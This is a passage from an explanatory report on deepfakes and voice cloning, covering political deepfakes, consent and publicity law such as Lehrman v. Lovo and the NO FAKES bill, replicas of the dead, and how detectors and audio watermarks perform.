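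Much of that gap may come from the harm done by apologising, because an apology confirms the accusation and the experiment had no condition in which the politician stayed silent. The researchers' analysis supports this reading, since only 0.20 of the total 1.22-point difference came through a stronger belief that the video was fake. However, participants did come to doubt genuine footage, so the experiment weakens confidence that video is immune to such doubt.

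People also dismiss real recordings that no politician has called fake. Barari and colleagues included real footage of Barack Obama, caught on a live microphone, hinting to Russia's president at a deal after the election. Half of the Republicans believed it was real, but only 20% of the Democrats did. For a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, the shares were 81% and 58%. Party loyalty affected judgments of real videos more than judgments of deepfakes. Participants in a study by Groh and colleagues also mistook the Obama clip for a fake more often than any other real video.

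A fact check can remove the dividend. When Schiff and colleagues followed a false claim with a statement rejecting it, the politician's gain disappeared, though the gain in that experiment had been only 0.08. A fact checker must first establish that the recording is genuine, which is one reason people are interested in signed records of how a file was made.

### Predictions and elections

*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025) recounts Chesney and Citron's warning that deepfakes could distort democratic debate, manipulate elections and endanger public safety. Some of what they feared has happened. Schiff and colleagues report that in Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president was a deepfake helped spur an unsuccessful coup. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his people to surrender, but it was so crude that it probably fooled few people.

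Elections have produced less evidence of harm from deepfakes than the warnings suggested. Nieman Lab concluded that deepfakes didn't play the role people had feared in the 2020 American election, when convincing ones were still hard to make. By 2024 most of that difficulty was gone. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections and argued that the alarm was exaggerated. Half of the deepfakes were not meant to deceive, and people could have made similar deceptive material cheaply without AI.

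In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) argues on philosophical grounds that the threat was overstated. Regina Rini had argued that recordings help keep people truthful in what they tell one another, because a witness who might be on tape has reason not to lie. In her view, if fakes made tapes worthless, ordinary testimony would suffer too. Sorell replies that recordings have no such role. People weigh a video against other evidence, and a fake has much effect only if it appears at the right moment and holds the attention of a distracted public.

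All of this is consistent with the view that the effect is hard to measure. A collection of known deepfakes omits the ones that nobody exposed, and calls and private messages often leave no public trace. Counting fakes also doesn't show how many votes they changed. Doubt is even harder to trace, because a voter who dismisses a real recording does nothing a researcher could count. An early experiment with a fake clip of Obama shows why this matters. According to Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here*, the deceptive versions didn't convince more people that he had insulted Trump, but they left many more unsure whether what they had seen was real.

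The harm done by a deepfake can be hard even to define, as a case from the 2026 midterm campaign shows. In October 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, published a video in which a deepfake of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said of the government shutdown, "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said this to a news outlet, but the footage was fabricated, and a small label marked it as AI-generated. A viewer who missed the label would have learned what Schumer really said but got a false impression of how he said it. The label experiments suggest that many who noticed the label would have kept that impression too, but no one has measured how the advertisement affected viewers' opinions.

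Shortly before the vote, CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026) quoted a campaign security specialist as saying, "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything." The experiments support the weaker claim that people question some recordings more than others, especially those that embarrass their own side. A single false denial did not reliably lower participants' trust in the media compared with silence. The experiments exposed each participant to only one or two denials, so it is unknown whether years of them would lower that trust.

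## Consent and legal rights over a voice and a face

Many people agree to be copied for money, at an employer's request, or for their own use, as a patient about to lose her voice might. Cloning calls for a more detailed agreement than an ordinary recording does, because a reference recording can be used to generate sentences that nobody had written when the person agreed. An actor who records an advertisement, by contrast, has read the script.

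### What an agreement has to settle

A simple yes leaves five questions open:

| Question | What can happen if the agreement doesn't answer it |
|---|---|
| Who may use the replica? | The company rents it out to its customers |
| For which words and settings? | The voice promotes a product or cause the person dislikes |
| For how long? | One fee pays for decades of use |
| May the company train other models on the recordings? | The recordings improve a product that competes with the person |
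| How can the person withdraw? | The person objects, but the replica keeps talking |

The effect of withdrawing consent depends on the cloning technique. A zero-shot system needs only a reference recording or an embedding, so a company that deletes both can no longer produce the voice. If the company fine-tuned a small, separate file of weights on the voice, it can delete that too. But if it trained the shared generator on the recordings, what the generator learned is spread over all its weights, and the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the generator without them. Published clips also stay in circulation, and anyone who has one can use it to make a new clone. It makes sense to ask separately for permission to train the shared generator, because the person can't easily take that permission back.

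An actor who licenses her voice can usually negotiate the terms. Her main risk is granting a broad licence for a single fee, because she may then lose later jobs to the clone. She can limit the licence to one audiobook, for example, and require her approval for any other use.

An employee's consent may not be free even when the terms are good. If the teacher's school asks her for an avatar that answers pupils' questions, she may agree only because she fears that refusing would harm her career. For this reason, European data-protection authorities consider an employee's consent unlikely to be free. Her agreement means more if she can refuse without being penalized, and if the school must switch off the avatar when she leaves so that it can't keep using her voice and face.

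In the third case, someone uploads a friend's voice message to clone the voice for a birthday joke. The friend didn't give permission to clone the voice by sending the message, and the uploader can't consent on the friend's behalf. Even if the joke is harmless, the service now has the recording and the uploader can make the voice say anything. The service can detect the missing consent only by checking with the friend.

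### How services check consent

The weakest check is a box that the user ticks. In March 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports reviewed six voice-cloning products and concluded that four lacked basic safeguards, as it announced in Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The testers used existing audio of an employee. According to IT Brew (2025), the results were:

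| Product | Check on consent |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration by the user |
| Descript | A recorded statement of consent, which Consumer Reports considered easy to bypass |
| Resemble AI | Somewhat stronger than a ticked box, but not reliable |

*AI voice-cloning scams* (Axios, 2025) reports that testers could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio with the first four products, none of which had a technical mechanism to ensure that the speaker had agreed. Consumer Reports later told a US Senate subcommittee that many of the services also failed to collect information identifying their customers. It argues that products with so few safeguards may already break consumer-protection law. The review is now 21 months old, so the companies may have changed their checks. It tested whether the products would stop someone from cloning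 a voice and didn't measure how often customers misuse them.

A stronger check is to have the speaker record a set statement. Microsoft's custom voice service, for example, requires speakers to give their name and say they know that a particular company will use recordings of their voice to make a synthetic version. Software transcribes the statement to check the words, and a voice check compares the speaker's voice with the reference recording.

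Requiring the speaker to read a consent statement aloud would stop someone from cloning a friend's voice for a birthday joke if they had only an old voice message. It is much weaker against someone who already has a clone, because the clone can read the statement and may well pass the voice check. A swindler can make the clone on a service that only asks users to tick a box, then use it to fool a service that requires the statement. Asking for a random sentence within a few seconds defeats old recordings, but a fast cloning program may still produce the sentence in time. Services can also run a detector for cloned speech or ask for an identity document, though neither helps with models that people download and run themselves.

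Even a perfect match shows only that the right person spoke, not that the teacher understood the terms or felt free to refuse them.

According to *Avatar V*, HeyGen requires explicit verification from the person whose avatar a customer wants to create, and that person can ask the company to remove their likeness at any time. Software and human moderators also review what customers upload and generate. This is the company's own description, and it does not include figures for how often the checks fail.

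Some rival services that HeyGen tested rejected videos of celebrities because of portrait rights, so HeyGen could compare Avatar V with Veo 3.1 on only 40 of its 70 cases and with Seedance 2.0 on 45. This safeguard protects only people whom the software recognises as famous, not a private person such as a teacher.

### Permission controls in Sora

OpenAI built more detailed controls into Sora, a video app it launched in September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos made a "cameo" by recording themselves turning their head and reading numbers aloud. They then chose whether only they, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone could use it. They could see any video that included them, even another user's unpublished draft, and could delete it or withdraw permission. Within days, OpenAI also let them write restrictions, such as a ban on political commentary.

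These settings were better than a ticked box at establishing who could use a person's likeness, in what contexts, and how that person could withdraw consent. However, they worked only inside the app and couldn't recall a video that someone had already downloaded.

OpenAI said it would block depictions of living public figures who hadn't made a cameo, but the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston appeared in videos without his permission soon after the launch. In October 2025, OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

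Living people had to opt in to being depicted in the app's videos by recording a cameo, but OpenAI at first allowed videos of historical figures without anyone's permission. Users made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI paused depictions of him after his estate complained. It then let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask it to stop using the dead person's likeness, but families still had to discover the videos themselves.

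### Lehrman v. Lovo

A New York lawsuit shows what the law can do when a company goes beyond what people agreed to. In *Opinion and Order*, federal judge Oetken (2025) decided which claims could go ahead. At that stage he had to assume the complaint was true, so the facts that follow are allegations.

The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage found work through Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers. In 2019, a user paid Sage $400 to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. In May 2020, another user hired Lehrman for $1,200 and promised to use his recordings only for internal, academic research. Both actors asked about the intended use before delivering anything, and both buyers gave written assurances.

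The buyers worked for Lovo, which sells synthetic voice-overs. Lovo cloned the two actors' voices and offered them to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", with full commercial rights. It also played part of Sage's real recording next to her clone in a presentation to investors. The actors discovered the clones in July 2023, when they heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman.

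Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the whole case. His main decisions were:

| Claim | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Can go ahead | The chat messages set out the work, the price and the limits on use |
| Use of a voice without written consent, under New York law | Can go ahead | The law can cover a recognisable clone |
| Copyright: playing Sage's own recording | Can go ahead | Lovo allegedly reproduced part of it to promote its product |
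| Copyright: training on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | The complaint never explained what training involves |
| Copyright: new speech in the cloned voices | Dismissed | Copyright doesn't cover new sounds that imitate a recording |
| Federal trademark and false-advertising claims | Dismissed | The actors had no protectable mark and didn't show relevant false claims |

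A sound recording's copyright covers only the particular sounds on it, which explains the copyright decisions. US law expressly allows someone to record other sounds that imitate them. The Sally Coleman clone produces new sounds when it reads a new sentence, however much they resemble Sage's voice. Oetken left open what would happen if a clone exactly reproduced a protected recording. The training claim is separate because it concerns what Lovo did with the original files. Oetken thought the actors might easily fix that claim by explaining the technology, though Lovo could then argue that training was fair use.

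Oetken also warned against using trademark law to create permanent rights in a person's identity that others can buy. He cited the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, who had assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society. After his death, the Society successfully brought claims against his granddaughter over her use of his name and likeness in her own business. A right meant to protect people can therefore restrict their families if they sign it away without limits.

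The contract claim depended on the actors having asked how their recordings would be used. New York law required the limits on use to be in writing because they had no end date. Oetken found that the Fiverr messages could meet this requirement even though the buyers had used screen names. Fiverr's standard terms didn't help Lovo either, since a basic voice-over purchase excluded commercials and Lovo hadn't bought the additional rights.

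Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law don't depend on such promises. They forbid anyone to use a living person's name, picture or voice in the state for advertising or trade without written consent. A newer section mentions digital replicas only of the dead, so Lovo argued that the law left out replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could count as a portrait, and he applied the same reasoning to voices.

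Claims under this statute expire after a year, normally counted from first publication, and Lovo had published some of the material more than a year before the suit. But a new publication starts a new one-year period, and a clone keeps producing new recordings. Oetken considered it plausible that these recordings had kept the claims from expiring, and left the question for later.

No court has answered it. The actors filed a revised complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits, and Lovo again asked Oetken to dismiss the case. Lovo then filed for bankruptcy, and on 28 May 2026 Oetken paused the case, less than three weeks before a hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company estimated its assets at $245,224. Lehrman and Sage wanted to represent other voice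 actors too, so even a complete victory might bring each actor little money. An agreement should also state what happens to a cloned voice if the company fails or is sold.

### Gaps in the older laws

New York's statute is a form of the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In the United States, this right comes mostly from state law and varies widely. HHR Art Law (2025) quotes the US Copyright Office's 2024 conclusion that these laws are often "written too narrowly to cover all types of digital replica uses". Some states protect only certain groups of people. A law limited to advertising and trade also does not cover the birthday joke, or a colleague who clones the teacher's voice to embarrass her.

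Biometric law applies at an earlier stage, when a company collects the data. Under a 2008 Illinois law, a company needs a written release before it takes a person's voiceprint or a scan of their facial geometry, and people can sue if it doesn't get one. It is uncertain how well this law fits cloning. There is a good argument that a speaker embedding is a voiceprint, since engineers train many speaker encoders to tell people apart. But a system that clones a voice by continuing a reference recording may never compute such an embedding, even if the clone is just as good.

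The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raises a similar problem. It gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify a person, but a cloning company uses a voice to imitate one. The ordinary rules still apply, because a recording of an identifiable person is personal data. The company needs a legal basis for using the recording, and a person who has consented may withdraw that consent at any time. The regulation exempts purely personal activities, which may cover the friend who uploads the message but not the company that processes it. It also doesn't protect the dead.

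### Performers' agreements

Actors have obtained some of the most specific terms on digital replicas through their union. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television contract requires producers to get an actor's consent for a replica and to give a reasonably detailed description of its intended use. It sets separate rules for replicas that an actor helps to make during a job and those that a producer assembles from existing material. The union's 2025 video-game contract lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike, so that a company can't keep producing their performances while they refuse to work.

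These contracts bind only the employers that sign them. A California law that took effect in January 2025 covers personal and professional services generally, so it might help a Californian teacher as well as an actor. It makes a replica clause unenforceable if the replica would do work that someone would otherwise have done in person, the contract doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically, and that person had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them. The law doesn't guarantee a fair price or a real chance to refuse.

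### New rights over a likeness

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, added voices to the state's protection of names, photographs and likenesses. It covers simulations as well as a person's actual voice, and applies to people who aren't famous. It also lets people sue the provider of a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission, though a general cloning program with many lawful uses may fall outside that rule. Parody, satire, comment and news are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects them, so a court may have to decide whether a particular parody is lawful.

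The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right throughout the United States. The May 2026 version is the fourth in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The bill would make people liable for distributing unauthorised replicas, and platforms liable for hosting replicas they know the person didn't consent to (S&P Global, 2026). Under the 2025 version, a living adult's licence for replicas could last at most ten years and had to be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.

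The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Some members had raised free-speech concerns but expected to resolve them before a full vote, Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

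The bill has exceptions for protected speech, but it raises the same concern as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, that platforms will delete lawful material to be safe. ArcaMax reports penalties of up to $750,000 for platforms that don't make a good-faith effort to remove unauthorised replicas. Suppose a platform thinks that a satirical clip has a 1% chance of costing it the maximum. Its expected loss is

0.01 × $750,000 = $7,500

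which is far more than most clips earn. Deleting the clip is the cheaper choice, even though it is probably lawful. The committee did adopt an amendment to limit liability, and a platform that acts in good faith should face a much smaller risk.

Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to amend its copyright act so that anyone could object when others publish a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent, whether or not money is involved. The draft exempts caricature, satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests. That limit is hard to apply, because good satire often resembles the real thing and some viewers will always miss the joke. The draft gave 31 March 2026 as its starting date, but a planned date doesn't prove that the protection is in force, so anyone who wants to rely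 on it would need to check the current act.

These laws overlap with the rules on intimate images and labelling, but they address a different wrong. Even when the replica of the teacher is labelled as synthetic, she may object to what it says in her voice.

### Replicas of the dead

The law usually gives control over a dead person's likeness to heirs or an estate, for a period that varies widely:

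| Law or proposal | Protection after death |
|---|---|
| Tennessee | 10 years, and longer if commercial use continues |
| New York | 40 years, for performers and others whose identity had commercial value |
| Danish draft of 2025 | 50 years |
| NO FAKES bill, 2025 version | Up to 70 years, if the heirs keep using the likeness |

Heirs can own such a right without knowing what the person would have wanted, and they may profit from consenting to a replica. Consent is clearest when the person gave it while alive, with answers to the same five questions. Even that consent can't cover everything, because the person can't hear what the replica says and object.

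Mourners who use chatbots often describe them as a comfort. In *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten people who had used chatbots while grieving. Some used a chatbot that imitated the person who had died, and others used one as a listener or friend. They reported benefits such as relief from isolation. The researchers deliberately chose active users, so the study provides little evidence about people who found the experience upsetting and stopped. Most of the conversations were in text, and a cloned voice or face might affect mourners differently.

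Relatives may object to a replica they didn't choose. In October 2025, Zelda Williams, daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge distinguish three parties involved in a replica of a dead person in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024). The data donor is the person whom the replica imitates, the data recipient holds the data after the donor's death, and the service interactant talks to the replica. One person may have two of these roles, but the parties' interests often conflict. For example, a daughter who inherits her mother's messages may want a replica that her brother can't bear to hear.

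"Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars" explores conflicts over consent through three invented products. In the first, a woman creates a replica of her grandmother, who never agreed to it. After a free trial ends, the replica starts using the grandmother's voice to recommend a food-delivery service. In the second, a dying mother leaves a replica for her eight-year-old son, and it begins to suggest that he will soon meet her in person. In the third, a father fully consents to a replica of himself and secretly pays for twenty years of the service, without his children's consent. After his death, one of them finds the conversations exhausting but can't end the service, because only the father had a contract with the company.

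Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore recommend that companies obtain consent from both the donor and the people who will talk to the replica. They also recommend that companies restrict the service to adults, make clear that users are talking to software, and explain the risks. They want companies to offer a dignified way to retire a replica, perhaps with a kind of digital funeral, so that a grieving user doesn't have to choose between keeping it for ever and abruptly deleting it.

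The scenarios are thought experiments, so they can't show how often such problems occur or whether the safeguards would prevent them. The age limit could also deny a bereaved child some comfort from a parent's voice. A recording that the mother made for her son would offer some of that comfort without the risk that a program generates a promise she never made. Mutual consent is easier to defend, but it needs a rule for families who disagree. A company could let the daughter talk to the replica privately and protect her brother from unwanted messages by making sure it never contacts him, though he may still object to the replica's existence.

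## Detecting and labelling cloned media

Someone who receives a recording often doesn't know how it was made. A detector is software that examines a recording for signs that a program produced it. The maker of a generator or camera can also mark each file with information about its origin, which other software can read later. Both approaches matter more now that listeners mistake many clones for real voices.

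### How engineers train a detector

A detector is usually a neural network that gives each recording or picture a score p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the item is synthetic. Engineers train it on labelled examples, with y = 1 for synthetic items and y = 0 for real ones, and minimise

L = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

A clone that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a real recording that scores 0.9 adds 2.30, so training penalises confident mistakes most. Because nobody specifies which clues to use, the network learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, including accidental differences in how they were collected. If all the real recordings came from telephones and all the clones from studios, the network could reach a low loss by recognising telephone audio.

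Many recent detectors build on a large network already trained on ordinary pictures or speech. *Deepfake Forensics Adapter* describes one based on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The detector keeps CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a small network that steers CLIP's attention towards signs of forgery. Another network analyses the eyes, nose and mouth, located using 81 facial landmarks, and a transformer combines the results. On videos from DFDC, a large collection released by Facebook, the detector had an equal error rate of 25.1%, meaning that it misclassified about a quarter of the real videos and a quarter of the fakes. The paper presents this as the lowest rate so far.

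Researchers most often report a detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But anyone who uses a detector has to choose a threshold, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee good results at that threshold.

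### What gives a fake away

Generators leave traces that detectors can use. A network that enlarges a coarse grid of numbers into a picture tends to produce faint regular patterns, which some detectors look for among the picture's frequencies. *Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists detectors that search for the seam around a swapped face or for flicker between frames. Others check for odd blinking, irregular head movements or the absence of the tiny changes in skin colour that a pulse causes in real video. Some engineers train detectors on fakes they make themselves, with typical faults such as a visible seam, so that the detectors don't depend on one generator's traces.

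A mismatch between lips and sound is another clue. The lips have to close for "p", "b" and "m", so a mouth that stays open during one of these sounds suggests editing. A detector can encode the sound with one network and the mouth with another, then measure how well the two encodings match. Wav2Lip was trained to produce lip movements that such a network scores as matching the sound, so its videos are likely to pass a similar check.

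Sun and colleagues argue that detectors of cloned voices will increasingly need phonetic detail, because modern vocoders leave fewer traces in the sound's frequencies. A person's voice may become creaky at certain points, and people lengthen the last syllables of a phrase in ways that depend on their language and style. Cloning systems rarely model these habits separately. Audible breaths and the small burst of air at the start or end of a word are also useful signs.

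A detector can also learn the habits of one person. In 2019, Shruti Agarwal, Hany Farid and colleagues measured 20 facial and head movements in videos of politicians and calculated how strongly each of the 190 pairs of movements were correlated in each clip. A clip was suspect if its correlations were unusual for that politician, whichever program had made it. This method needs plenty of genuine video and a separate model for each person. It may also become less effective as systems such as Avatar V learn a person's movements from a reference video.

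### How well detectors recognise cloned voices

ASVspoof 5 is a public challenge for detectors of synthetic speech. Its database has speech from about 2,000 people and attacks made with 32 programs (Wang, 2026). Participants could train on fakes from eight text-to-speech systems, and the final test used 16 other attacks, according to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025). Many test recordings had also been compressed or sent through a real telephone, and some attacks included a filter designed to mislead automatic checks.

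Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, report that many of the 53 teams did well, but that these filters and compression by neural networks made detection harder. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an overall equal error rate of 3.6%. Its rate varied more across attacks (0.5% to 7.7%) than across kinds of compression (2.9% to 4.5%). On SpoofCeleb, an easier benchmark, its rate was 0.03%.

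Compression had a greater effect on the detector in *ASASVIcomtech* (2024). Its equal error rate was 1.17% on clean recordings but rose sharply both after MP3 compression followed by the neural codec EnCodec and after a codec that limits speech to telephone quality. EnCodec probably raises the error rate because a neural codec rebuilds the waveform with the same kind of decoder that many cloning systems use, so even a genuine recording may carry traces of a generator.

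Commercial detectors now do very well on this test. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about a company's detector, cites an academic leaderboard on which four commercial systems have equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79%. This is good evidence that software can recognise cloned speech. However, the attacks date from 2024 or earlier, before cloning systems such as ZONOS3-Mini existed, and the companies could train on any data they liked. Fakes are also far more common in the test than on the telephone, where almost all calls are real. They make up 542,086 of the 680,774 test recordings, or four in five, according to figures in *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026).

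### The gap between the laboratory and the internet

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on material that people had come across. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media or TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service, had flagged as suspicious in 2024. They ran three open detectors for each medium on this material and on the data each detector's developers had used. They also trained the open detectors further on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest. Finally, they tested 22 commercial models.

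| Medium | Average AUC on the developers' data | Average AUC on the new material | Best accuracy after further training | Accuracy of the best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 69% | 82% |

Without further training, the open detectors did little better than guessing. Retraining them on recent material recovered much of the lost performance on audio, so old training data was a large part of the problem there. The commercial models were only slightly better than the retrained ones on audio and video.

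The material was probably harder than average, because people tend to submit files they can't judge for themselves. But the audio results for commercial models may be too favourable. When Chandra and colleagues couldn't trace a recording to a source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The tools also date from December 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

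Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Fit for Purpose?* reports that no academic or government detector reached an AUC of 0.75 on real political deepfakes, and that paid tools did better but often let many fakes through. In *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) made fake faces with nine commercial online services and found that detectors that did well on academic data struggled with these faces.

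### Why detectors fail

Several studies changed one condition at a time, which gives a better idea of the causes:

| Study | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | More kinds of fake | Average AUC of 24 detectors | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Li and colleagues | Strong video compression | Average AUC of 8 detectors | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| *TalkingHeadBench* | Unfamiliar generator and faces, instead of faces alone | Fakes caught by the best detector, at 1% false alarms | 99% | 87% |
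| *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* | A visible logo over the picture | Accuracy of one detector | 99.8% | 65.8% |
| *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* | Subtitles | Accuracy of the same detector | 99.8% | 72.6% |

**New generators.** Li and colleagues made 53,196 fake videos of 59 celebrities with 22 methods. Eight detectors trained on one kind of face swap averaged an AUC of 0.91 on fakes from HyperReenact, which transfers one person's movements to another, but only 0.46 on talking heads from SadTalker. A score below 0.5 means the detectors tended to rate these fakes as more genuine than real videos.

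The best detector in that study, Effort, did no better than chance on some newer material. In *DeepfakeGenome*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Effort and 14 other detectors on fakes from four old methods, then tested them on fakes from 59 newer ones. Effort had an AUC of 0.96 on pictures from generative adversarial networks but 0.44 on pictures from closed commercial models. No detector averaged above 0.73. Most of the 59 methods generate entire faces, so the results apply only partly to replicas of real people, but they show that a detector that ranks first on one test may do poorly on another.

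Xiong, Patel and colleagues (2025) discarded about 63% of the videos they generated for *TalkingHeadBench* because the videos had obvious faults or all the screening detectors caught them too easily. A detector called TALL confidently recognised 188 fakes made by the program EMOPortraits when its training had included that program. It missed 72 of these fakes, or 38%, when its training included neither the program nor the faces. Maps of what influenced its decisions showed that it often relied on the background instead of the face in these failures.

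**Compression.** Strong compression removes fine detail, including many of the traces a generator leaves. In the tests by Li and colleagues, medium compression lowered the average AUC only from 0.72 to 0.70, so the damage depends heavily on how much a platform compresses a video. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, ordinary JPEG compression and image enhancement also reduced the performance of still-image detectors.

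For *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues collected clips from five video and social media platforms and made further fakes with 26 methods. One detector's accuracy fell from 99% on an older benchmark to 69% on the platform clips. Logos, subtitles, scrolling comments and stickers added before posting all made detection less accurate. Including such additions in the training data raised accuracy by only about five percentage points.

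Retouching caused both false alarms and missed fakes. Heavy skin smoothing raised the share of real faces that one detector labelled fake from 27% to 39%, while heavy brightening raised the share of fakes that it labelled real from 22% to 35%. A beauty filter could therefore cause a detector to flag a genuine video of the teacher as fake. Facial expressions had less effect, with another detector correctly classifying about 79% of neutral faces and 74% of contemptuous ones.

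Background music causes a similar problem for audio detectors. In tests by Chandra and colleagues, it lowered the accuracy of retrained detectors by 18 percentage points and raised the share of fakes they missed by 26 points. Accuracy was also 7 points lower for languages other than English.

### What an alarm means

Suppose a telephone company screens a million calls with a detector that catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of real calls. If one call in 1,000 is cloned, the results are:

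| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned calls | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Real calls | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are right:

950 / 50,900 = 1.9%

A call the detector flags is 19 times as likely to be cloned as an average call, so the detector has some use. But real calls are so much more common than cloned ones that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only about one real call in 1,000 while still catching 95% of clones.

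The assumed error rates are somewhat better than those of the best commercial audio model that Chandra and colleagues tested. That model detected 84% of the fakes, and its other published scores imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 7% of real recordings. If one call in 1,000 were cloned, about 1.1% of the calls it flagged would be clones.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss many fakes when few false alarms are allowed. In one *TalkingHeadBench* test, the detector DeepFake-Adapter had an AUC of 0.99 on fakes made with the program AniPortrait. It caught 58% of them at a 1% false alarm rate, and 6% at a 0.1% rate. The 6% figure is very uncertain because the test used at most 1,600 real videos, so a 0.1% rate allows only one or two false alarms.

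Choosing a threshold is even harder when recordings come from mixed sources. Suppose real recordings score 0.1 and fakes 0.3 on one platform, while on another real recordings score 0.5 and fakes 0.7. The AUC is a perfect 1 on each platform, but no single threshold separates real recordings from fakes on both. *When AUC Misleads* found that, for this reason, averaging the AUC over separate datasets consistently overstates how well a detector performs.

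A telephone company therefore shouldn't block calls because of such an alarm. In the example, it would cut off more than 50 real callers for every clone it stopped. An alarm is more useful on calls that already look risky. If one in ten urgent requests for a secret payment came from a clone, 68% of the alarms on those calls would be right. Even then, the sensible response is to call the person back on a known number, which a bank should do for any such request, whether or not there is an alarm.

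In court, the danger is that people confuse a detector's accuracy with the probability that a particular recording is fake. If the other evidence suggests a 20% chance that a recording is fake, an alarm from the same detector raises it to 83%:

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83

That leaves a one in six chance that the recording is genuine. The calculation also assumes that the 95% and 5% figures apply to recordings like the one in dispute. If it has music, strong compression or speech in a language the developers hardly tested, the right figures may be unknown. A court should ask for error rates on similar material, and for evidence that doesn't depend on the detector, such as the original file or a witness to the conversation. Otherwise a false alarm could help someone disown a genuine recording.

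### Watermarks in sound

A watermark is a signal deliberately hidden in generated media so that the right software can easily recognise it later. Detectors instead search for traces that a generator leaves by accident.

AudioSeal, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, uses two networks that learn together. The first receives a recording s and produces a very quiet signal δ of the same length, which the program adds to it:

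s′ = s + δ

The second network estimates from the result the probability that each measurement in the waveform carries the mark. Training rewards the first network for keeping the mark inaudible, partly by hiding it beneath louder sounds at similar frequencies, and rewards both networks when the second one finds it. Before the second network receives the recording, the engineers edit it, for example by compressing it or adding noise, so that the networks learn to produce a mark that survives such changes. They also replace random stretches with unmarked sound, which teaches the second network to locate the mark precisely.

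AudioSeal can find a short, marked clone inside a genuine recording. A ten-second clip with 16,000 measurements a second has 160,000 in total. If someone had replaced two seconds of it with marked synthetic speech, AudioSeal should flag about 32,000 measurements and show where they are.

The watermark can also carry a 16-bit message, which might identify the model that made the recording. There are 65,536 possible codes, so if an unmarked recording produced random bits, it would match a particular code only once in 65,536 times. In a million real calls, that would cause about 15 false alarms, compared with almost 50,000 for the detector in the example. Finding a watermark is therefore much stronger evidence than a detector's alarm.

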